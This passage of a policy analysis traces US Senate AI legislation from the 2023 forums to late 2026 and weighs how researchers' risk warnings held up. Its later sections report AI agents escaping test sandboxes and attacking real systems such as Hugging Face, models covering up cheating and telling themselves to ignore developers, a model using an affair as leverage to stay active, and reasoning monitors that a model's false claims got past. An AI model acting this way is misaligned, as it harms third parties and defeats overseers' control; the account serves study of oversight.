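| Proof of safety before release (Bengio, Russell) | Companies may volunteer for a government review. Bills would go further |
| Planning for job losses (Korinek) | A bill to collect better data had a Senate hearing in July |
| Strict data protection (Nyarko) | Privacy bills failed while Schumer led the majority |

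### How the setting changed

Schumer controlled the Senate's schedule for less than eight months after the roadmap appeared. In November 2024 voters elected Donald Trump president and gave Republicans a Senate majority, and John Thune of South Dakota became majority leader in January 2025. Rounds and Young were then in the majority, but neither decided which bills reached a vote.

Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, list bipartisan bills that failed before the change, covering deceptive AI in elections, disclosure in political ads, high-risk AI and personal data. Schumer blamed Senate Republicans for walking away from negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg, who run the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had asked him in June 2023 to open the meetings. They think the closed forums contributed to the bills' failure, because the press and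 the public learned too little about the proposals to see a need for action.

Secrecy does not explain the failure of the election bills well, because the Senate considered them in public. The Rules Committee approved three of them in a public session on the day of the roadmap's release. On 31 July 2024 Senator Amy Klobuchar asked the full Senate to pass two of them without a formal vote, and a Republican objected. Secrecy may have done more damage to ideas that no committee had taken up, such as Bengio's off-switch, because few people outside the forums heard the case for them.

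Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. Developers of the most powerful models no longer had to report their safety tests to the government. Senators who had treated the order as a starting point now had to decide whether to write its requirements into law under a president who opposed mandatory rules.

### The research resource and the $32 billion

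The National Science Foundation started the National AI Research Resource as a pilot in January 2024. ASME's *Senate Reintroduces Bipartisan CREATE AI Act to Codify National AI Research Resource* notes that it began under Biden's order. The pilot survived the order's repeal, and MeriTalk reported that it was still running in April 2026 without permanent status. A pilot is less useful to a university than a permanent program because a professor can't safely plan a five-year project around computers that an agency may withdraw after two years.

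The CREATE AI Act, which Venkatasubramanian and the roadmap supported, would make the National AI Research Resource permanent. The bill expired at the end of 2024 with the Congress that had been considering it. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a House version in March 2025. Young, Heinrich and Rounds, three of the four senators who wrote the roadmap, reintroduced the bill in the Senate with Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, on 29 April 2026. In *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans* (2026), from Young's office, the sponsors presented it as a way to make AI safer and more reliable and to train workers. The bill then went to the Commerce Committee, according to the text of the U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act*.

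The bill moved further in the House, where the science committee voted 29 to 0 on 25 June to send an amended version to the full House, according to LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025), which shows no later action. House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026) lists endorsements from an engineers' association and a technology industry group, among others. Unless both chambers pass the same text before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce the bill a third time.

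This was the easiest of the researchers' requests. Investors and professors had asked for it, members of the Working Group sponsored it, and nobody on the House committee voted against it. Its slow progress suggests that the roadmap faced obstacles besides disagreement, since a leader must also decide that a bill deserves time on a crowded schedule.

The spending target fared worse. Under the roadmap's schedule, spending would have reached $32 billion in fiscal year 2026, which ended in September. When the forums met, federal civilian spending on AI research was only a few billion dollars a year, depending on what agencies count as AI, and the National Science Foundation's whole budget was about $9 billion. Congress never passed the emergency money that was supposed to close the gap.

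In 2025 the administration asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation by more than half. Congress refused most of the cut in January 2026, so universities kept much of their existing support but did not get the increase Reif wanted. The administration's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 nevertheless supported the National AI Research Resource and called for work on interpreting and controlling AI systems, subjects that Reif, Bengio and Russell had all wanted the government to fund. The plan set goals for agencies, but only Congress could provide new money for them.

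### Testing without a power to stop release

The roadmap recommended funding the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center kept testing models under voluntary agreements with developers, but put more emphasis on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and the capabilities of foreign AI. It also became responsible for opposing foreign regulation that the department considered burdensome.

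The institute's new mission is narrower, but it still covers the risk that Titus studied. Measuring how much a model helps someone make a pathogen is the same scientific task under either name. The change was a bigger setback for work on bias and for anyone who hoped the institute would become the regulator that Bengio and Russell had in mind.

Federal rules still partly meet Narayanan's request for evidence before agencies buy AI. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which sets rules for federal agencies, replaced the Biden administration's instructions on AI with memo M-25-21, which still required agencies to list their uses of AI every year and to test high-impact systems before using them. A benefits agency, for example, would have to check a tool that flags fraud before letting it affect anyone's payments. Narayanan had wanted outside auditors to keep checking systems after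 release, but agencies mostly check their own, and senior officials can waive the requirements.

The main federal measure for private developers is an executive order from June 2026. It asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to Cameron (2026) in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. The title is fair, since the same administration had repealed Biden's order 16 months earlier. However, Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that the order is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. If officials found that a model helps people break into power stations, the company could still release it the next day. Under Bengio's plan, the company would have had to satisfy a regulator first.

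Outsiders cannot easily judge the tests because the White House did not publish the framework for them that it finished in August, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. There can be good reasons to hide the details of a bioweapons test, since a list of dangerous questions would help people trying to make such weapons. It is harder to see why the general procedure should be secret. At the end of September, the White House unveiled an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with companies. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

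### Bills that would make testing compulsory

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Both belonged to the Judiciary subcommittee that had questioned Bengio and Russell in July 2023, and Hawley had stayed away from the forums. Their bill would create a testing program in the Department of Energy. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part before deployment or face fines of at least $1 million a day. Bengio supported this kind of compute threshold, which the Working Group avoided. As introduced, the bill would not make release depend on the test results, so developers would not have to prove that their models are safe. It has not become law.

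The House proposal of June 2026 came from Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reported that the draft would also write several existing federal programs into law. A safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Audits twice a year are also a poor match for release decisions, because a developer that passes in January could train and release a much more capable model by April.

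A Senate draft comes closest to what Bengio and Russell asked for. Thune, Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, were negotiating it in September 2026. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays Reuters' account from two Senate aides and two other people familiar with the talks:

- Developers would have a duty of care, meaning that they would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. Alondra Nelson had asked for a duty of this kind in October 2023, though for harms in general.
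- The government could block the release of certain models that it judged unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court.
- The rules would cover models with the most advanced capabilities. This resembles the roadmap's capabilities-based risk regime more than a compute threshold.

The negotiators had published no text and had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. Cruz had already canceled one committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

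Even this draft seems to differ from the researchers' proposal on who carries the burden of proof. As the aides describe it, officials would have to judge a model unsafe and then defend that judgment in court, whereas Bengio and Russell wanted the developer to show that the model was safe. The difference matters most when tests are inconclusive. If evaluators can't tell whether a model is hiding an ability, the government may have to let it go ahead under the draft, but the researchers' proposal would make the developer wait. A court challenge could narrow or widen the difference, depending on how much the judges defer to the government's experts.

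Congress's only action on the roadmap's AGI item has been to order the Pentagon, in the defense authorization act of December 2025, to set up a steering committee on the future of AI, including AGI. The committee is to study where the technology is heading, what rivals are doing, and how the military should adopt and govern such systems. The Working Group had also placed AGI under national security. The committee may produce a better definition of AGI, but it has no authority over civilian laboratories.

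### The dispute over state laws

Because Congress passed so little, states wrote their own AI laws, and companies asked Congress to override those laws. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have blocked most state regulation of AI for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. In December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order cannot cancel a state law by itself.

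Since then, congressional drafts have tied federal AI safety rules to overriding state laws. The Obernolte-Trahan draft in the House would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, and the Senate draft would also override state AI laws. Tech Times reported that labor unions and consumer advocates opposed the House draft and that House Democrats rejected it within hours of its release, although a Democrat co-wrote it.

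The companies have a reasonable point about frontier models. If California and New York required different tests of the same model, a developer would do some work twice with little gain in safety. The argument is weaker for AI that makes decisions about people, because a federal law on catastrophic risk would offer no substitute for New York City's law on hiring software, which Julia Stoyanovich already thought too weak. With broad wording, Congress could give Bengio part of what he wanted while taking away some of the little that Stoyanovich already had. It could avoid that trade with wording that covered only how developers build and test the most capable models.

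### Jobs, privacy and intimate images

Korinek wanted the government to plan for a world in which AI could do most work. The closest specific step in the roadmap was to welcome a bill that would have required the Bureau of Labor Statistics to record how automation affected workers, including jobs lost, jobs created and changes in the skills employers want. The bill, which would also have set up an advisory board, expired at the end of 2024. If senators had accepted Korinek's 12-month deadline in November 2023, the plan would have been due in November 2024, 20 months before the July 2026 hearing on a newer data bill, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act.

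The sixth forum and the roadmap had both reached agreement on a goal for privacy, but that agreement did little to advance legislation. In June 2024, after House Republican leaders objected, a House committee canceled its meeting on the American Privacy Rights Act minutes before it was due to start. The bill's opponents included companies that did not want individuals to be able to sue them and states that did not want to lose their stricter laws. Both disputes were years older than the forums, and a general endorsement from four senators did not settle them.

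The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed on 19 May 2025, is the clearest success on any subject in the roadmap. It criminalizes knowingly publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated fakes. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group had supported considering legislation on these images and on "other harmful deepfakes".

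Little of this came from the university researchers, who had written more about election fakes, provenance and labels. Cruz and Klobuchar, who later negotiated over catastrophic risk, sponsored the bill. It had advantages over the researchers' proposals because the victims were easy to identify, many of them were teenagers, and the law put duties on platforms and people who publish images rather than on AI developers. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2.

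### How researchers have addressed senators since

The Senate does not appear to have repeated the closed forums. When Hickok and Rotenberg warned the next leader against doing so on 30 November 2026, they described only the nine held in 2023. *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026) reports that Schumer did request another closed session in September 2026. He wanted senior officials to brief all senators on how the administration was testing powerful models, limiting technology transfers to China and preparing for cyberattacks that use AI. Secrecy is easier to justify for this briefing than for the forums, since the officials would discuss classified information. But the briefing would also exclude independent researchers, so senators would hear about the tests only from the government that ran them.

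Researchers have mostly returned to public hearings. In September 2024, Helen Toner of Georgetown and David Evan Harris of UC Berkeley testified to the Blumenthal-Hawley subcommittee along with former employees of AI companies. Carol Rogers of Indiana University submitted testimony for the workforce hearing in July 2026.

In April 2026, Bernie Sanders held a panel of researchers on the danger of losing control of AI, in a format between a hearing and a forum. Citizen Portal's *Researchers on Sanders panel* (2026), an AI-written summary of the video, reports that David Krueger, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, distinguished today's chatbots from agents that pursue goals for long periods without supervision. If an agent's goals differ from what people intended, it may use strategies that people can't foresee or detect. Krueger said researchers still could not reliably give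 a system the goals they wanted, or tell when they had failed.

Bengio, who works at the same university, had made much the same argument to the eighth forum. The panelists could add a laboratory example in which a model instructed to stay active until a set time searched a company's email, found evidence of an executive's affair and wrote a message that used it as leverage. They asked for research on alignment, safety checks before deployment, and funding and regulation that reward safety. These requests had barely changed in 28 months, but this time anyone could watch the video and judge how well the researchers answered. However, the forums had two hosts from each party, and a panel hosted by one senator on the left is less likely to lead to a bill that 60 senators will support.

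### Prospects for the next Congress

Democrats won the November 2026 midterms and will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats from January, according to The Irish Times' *Chuck Schumer defeats Chris Van Hollen to keep US Senate Democratic leadership* (2026). They chose Schumer as majority leader in a secret ballot on 1 December, MPR News' *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen* (2026) reported, so he will have a second chance to act on the roadmap.

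AI was one of the main issues in Maryland Senator Chris Van Hollen's challenge to Chuck Schumer. Van Hollen said the Senate "moves like a glacier" compared with the risks, and promised to change procedures that let bills stall when powerful companies oppose them (Popli, 2026, *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*). His plan included mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, liability for developers and a joint House-Senate committee (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). He also wanted a vote on an antitrust bill that would stop the largest platforms from favoring their own products, a proposal similar to Ganesh Sitaraman's nondiscrimination rules.

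Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado had asked both candidates for a "day-one plan". In a letter of 19 November (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026), he called for outside evaluation of models and suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without people in control. The researchers' main proposals in 2023 did not include such a ban.

He also suggested a Senate select committee on AI. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico had called for one in September (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*), and Ruben Gallego of Arizona made the same request in his office's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*. Like the forums, such a committee could deal with AI as a whole, but it would have a staff and could hold public hearings for years. The resolution that created it would determine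 whether it could also approve bills. If it could not, it might study AI thoroughly and then hand its findings to the same committees that received the roadmap.

Reuters reported that Trahan plans a House bill that would have independent experts test leading models against safety standards. Abdul El-Sayed, a new senator from Michigan, campaigned for an independent agency to police AI developers. Schumer said in November that his priority was protecting consumers from the energy costs of data centers. That is understandable after an election in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor, according to the exit poll that Hickok and Rotenberg cite. But capping electricity bills would not make AI models safer.

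Any strict law also has to get past Trump, who has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules. If all 56 Democrats supported a bill, they would need four Senate Republicans to end a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 11 Senate Republicans and two-thirds of the House. Democrats could instead attach AI rules to a bill Congress has to pass every year, such as the defense authorization. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters that a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition, and that legislation was much more likely than people expected.

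## How the risk arguments of December 2023 have fared by December 2026

Evidence on the risks that Bengio and Russell described has improved in the three years since the eighth forum. In December 2023 Bengio conceded that nobody could be very confident about dangers that researchers had not reproduced in a laboratory. In 2026 he said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* that "we're starting to see empirical evidence" of them.

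Bengio was discussing the second International AI Safety Report, which he chairs and which more than 100 experts helped to write. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists four other forum participants among its contributors: Daron Acemoglu, Arvind Narayanan, Alondra Nelson and Russell. They had raised very different worries with the Senate, from wages to faulty products to extinction.

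### How close AGI is

Bengio's range for AGI, a few years to a few decades, runs from about now to the middle of the century. That range is too wide for three years of progress to refute, but the progress can show whether senators should have taken the early end seriously.

Bengio pointed out in his statement that the best language model of 2019 could not reliably count to ten. When Anthropic wrote its first safety policy in September 2023, language models were still essentially chat programs. By February 2026 they could browse the web, run code, operate a computer and carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI has since organized 10,000 AI agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Russell doubted that language models alone would lead to AGI, but he noted in 2023 that many laboratories were trying to build agents out of them. Those agents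 are now the main products.

The pace has also increased. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in November 2026 that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), which relays the finding from The Verge, reports that METR attributed the speedup to the company's extensive use of AI in its own research.

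"Well-specified" is an important limit because a programmer can check whether code passes a test, but much of the other mental work that AGI would have to do has no such test. The evidence makes the early end of Bengio's range look more plausible than it did in 2023, but it does not show that anyone has reached AGI.

Experts already disagreed widely in their expectations when the forums were held. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined forecast was a 10 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks 2026) reports that by July 2026 economists and mathematicians expected AI to have large effects soon, and an open letter called for action on possible economic disruption. This supports Bengio only indirectly,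 because a large economic effect does not require AGI.

His argument for starting early has held up, since Congress has still not passed the kind of law he proposed.

### AI systems that broke into other computers

Russell wanted developers to prove that an AI system would never break into other computers. In 2026 several systems did.

The largest known case began at OpenAI in July, during an internal test of hacking skills. The company had reduced its models' safeguards for the test and run the models in a sandbox, an environment that is supposed to be cut off from the internet. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that thousands of agents got out and hundreds took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and whose chief executive had attended the first forum. According to the Japanese news site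 Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026), the agents used an internal service for sharing software components to post messages to each other and to reach the internet.

The disclosure led other companies to check their own tests. Meta and Google found that their models had entered real companies' systems. Anthropic found four incidents and analyzed them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September. In each exercise, a Claude model had to retrieve a secret "flag" from a fictional target. The instructions said there was no internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the environment and left the connection open.

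| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database | Repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
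| Internal research model | Broke into outside accounts | Wrongly concluded that it was on a copy of the internet, and stopped when it found its mistake |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it could not abort the task | Anthropic has not yet analyzed this case in depth |

In July, Anthropic had described its first three cases as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to treat the targets as simulated. It later withdrew that explanation. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident and varied the evidence that the systems were real. When that evidence was stronger, the model acknowledged more possible harm but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model, which had stopped in the actual incident, kept attacking in most reruns.

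Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly to finish the task. This resembles Russell's King Midas problem. The exercise rewarded finding the flag, and the instructions did not specify which systems were off limits.

Skeptics reasonably reply that these were ordinary security failures. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that many security experts argued basic controls could have prevented many of the incidents. Anthropic agrees that its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated. The models were also trying to hack something because someone had asked them to.

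Better isolation would not have prevented every case, though. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test in which the model took a series of unauthorized actions. On 20 September, a month after OpenAI announced stronger controls, an agent working on a search task unrelated to hacking found another gap and sent questions to a public chatbot.

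The incidents are weaker evidence for Bengio's larger fear, an AI system that deceives people and resists shutdown to protect its own goals. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the exercise. It searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no other case as serious. The odds of a break-in can't be estimated from that search, because most of the models had no chance to reach the internet. OpenAI's record on deception is more troubling. Fried and Sabin report that some of its models left instructions for later stages of their own work to cover up cheating, and that an unreleased model wrote itself directions to ignore messages from its developer.

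Andrew Ng's calculation gave other AI systems only a 1 percent chance of failing to notice or stop a dangerous one. Anthropic later tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught them reliably, but those that review a model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted the written claim that the target was simulated. Although one miss does not establish a failure rate, it suggests that the bad reasoning behind an attack can also disable a safeguard, and therefore that the steps in Ng's calculation are not independent.

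Regulators applying Russell's red line would presumably have taken Mythos 5 off the market. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks did not indicate misbehavior this severe. But the main model in the Hugging Face attack was a research model that OpenAI never planned to sell. Russell's rule is about release, so it would not have covered that model, and neither would Ng's plan to regulate only applications. Bengio's demand for evidence before full training comes closest to covering it.

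### How much AI adds to biological risk

Since the forums, researchers have several times made the comparison that Titus asked for, between people with AI and people with the internet alone.

OpenAI published one of the first in January 2024, in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. The company recruited 50 biology experts and 50 students. All of them could use the internet, and half of each group also had GPT-4. On a ten-point accuracy scale, average scores were higher with GPT-4, by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. Neither difference was statistically significant, so chance could explain both.

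A year later the gap was larger. Anthropic reported a small trial in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. People without AI averaged 25 percent on written plans, and people with the new model averaged 63 percent. Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for the model that month.

Laboratory work has proved harder for AI to improve than written plans. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomized trial, run by the research organization Active Site in the summer of 2025, in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks over several weeks. Only 5.2 percent of those with AI (four people) completed the core sequence, against 6.6 percent of those with the internet alone (five people). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI raised success on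 a typical task by a factor of 1.4, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, a reduction, to 2.62.

So few people finished in either group that the trial could not have detected a modest benefit, but its results make a large one unlikely for novices using the models of mid-2025. Anthropic (2026), explaining its revised safety policy, described the results of a large laboratory trial it had supported as ambiguous and noted that more powerful models come out before such studies finish. Because of this delay, the regular measurements Titus wanted will usually describe the previous generation of models.

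Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing does not show that the risk is high. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Zeng and Zhu, 2025) reports that three leading companies added safeguards when they released new models because their tests could not rule out that the models could help with biological weapons. The companies used Titus's kind of evidence but responded to the uncertainty more as Bengio would have, by taking precautions.

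### What happened to the companies' own policies

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped from its Responsible Scaling Policy the commitment to pause that Jared Kaplan had described to the senators. The original commitment covered deployment as well as training, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. The new version separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and many of the company's plans are now public goals instead of "hard commitments". Anthropic gave three reasons: tests had not shown clearly when a model crossed a danger threshold, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and no company could meet the strictest security requirements alone. Firstpost reported that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition".

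The change bears out the main objection to leaving such decisions to companies, and Anthropic's reasons largely support Malo Bourgon's warning about commercial pressure.

Kaplan's "race to the top" still had some success. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, and California, New York and the European Union began to require developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic also promised a public risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, though none of its models required that review when it announced the change.

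OpenAI, whose 2023 statement was vaguer about stopping, has stopped some of its work twice. After the Hugging Face attack, it spent two weeks without running reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the models it was preparing for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The escape on 20 September led it to pause training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed in August that both OpenAI and Anthropic spoke of "pacing" but neither was stopping altogether. Anthropic argued then that its guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might require a pause, but the next month it published its finding that its models had been reckless.

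The September escape also tested a newer idea, the safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI's case for the training run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The first assumption was false, but the second held, since the monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began to check three minutes later.

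Stopping the agent took about another two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch had failed. OpenAI has since built a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researchers' own programs include no way to stop. The output also stops if the control itself breaks down. In 35 seconds, though, 10,000 agents could still do about 97 hours of combined work.

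This is the closest thing yet to the off-switch Bengio wanted, but OpenAI controls it. It also works only on the company's computers, so it could not stop a stolen copy of a model.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out a broader system of overlapping defenses, which Bengio had also recommended. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not think alignment alone can prevent harm yet. This view agrees with what Bengio told the Senate in 2023.

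OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. Russell had also used those industries as models. There, a regulator examines the safety case, whereas at OpenAI an internal advisory group may review the decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. An outside engineer might have questioned the assumption about internet access before the run began, especially two months after the Hugging Face attack.

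The precautions are also expensive. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the model activity it covers. A rival that skipped the monitoring would avoid that expense, and Bengio had predicted that competition would push organizations to cut back on checking AI systems. So far OpenAI has increased its checks instead, but only after a serious failure.

The federal government has begun to influence model releases without the formal veto that Bengio and Russell proposed. Hiscott and colleagues report that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, so that officials could assess it. The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict two models because of their hacking abilities. OpenAI's 2023 statement to the Senate requested no specific law, but its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments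 to strengthen the public institutions that test models before release and to require developers to secure their systems. It does not ask for a regulator that could refuse permission for a release.

### Feared harms that have not occurred

The skeptics at the eighth forum can point to disasters that have not happened. No known pandemic or mass-casualty biological attack has come from AI. No one has shown that an AI system has permanently escaped human control, and people were able to regain control of the agents in the disclosed incidents. Neither Bengio nor Russell predicted disaster within three years, but anyone who read the 2023 warnings that way would have been wrong.

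Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud and biological misuse. Safeguards may have prevented serious harm, or the people involved may have been incapable of causing it, and a count of blocked accounts doesn't show which.

Open-weight models are a better test because their developers cannot block users. More than three years after Meta released Llama 2, people have downloaded and modified many stronger models, and no known catastrophe has followed. This supports Martin Casado's view that the danger was exaggerated, and it suggests that applying Bengio's restrictions to the models of 2023 would have been premature.

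The laboratory trial found little benefit from the AI of mid-2025, but a future open-weight model may be much more useful to an attacker. The technical problem Bengio described also remains. The 2026 safety report finds open-weight models particularly vulnerable to people who want to get around their safeguards, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

Casado had also argued that open software is safer because thousands of people look for its flaws. The Wire reports that in the autumn of 2026, an OpenAI model scanned the Linux kernel, the core of a very widely used open-source system, and found 948 flaws that could let a user gain extra control over a computer. People had missed these flaws despite decades of public inspection. But because the code was open, the model could examine it and write repairs, which a human researcher then reviewed. Nobody can yet repair an AI model's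 weights in this way.
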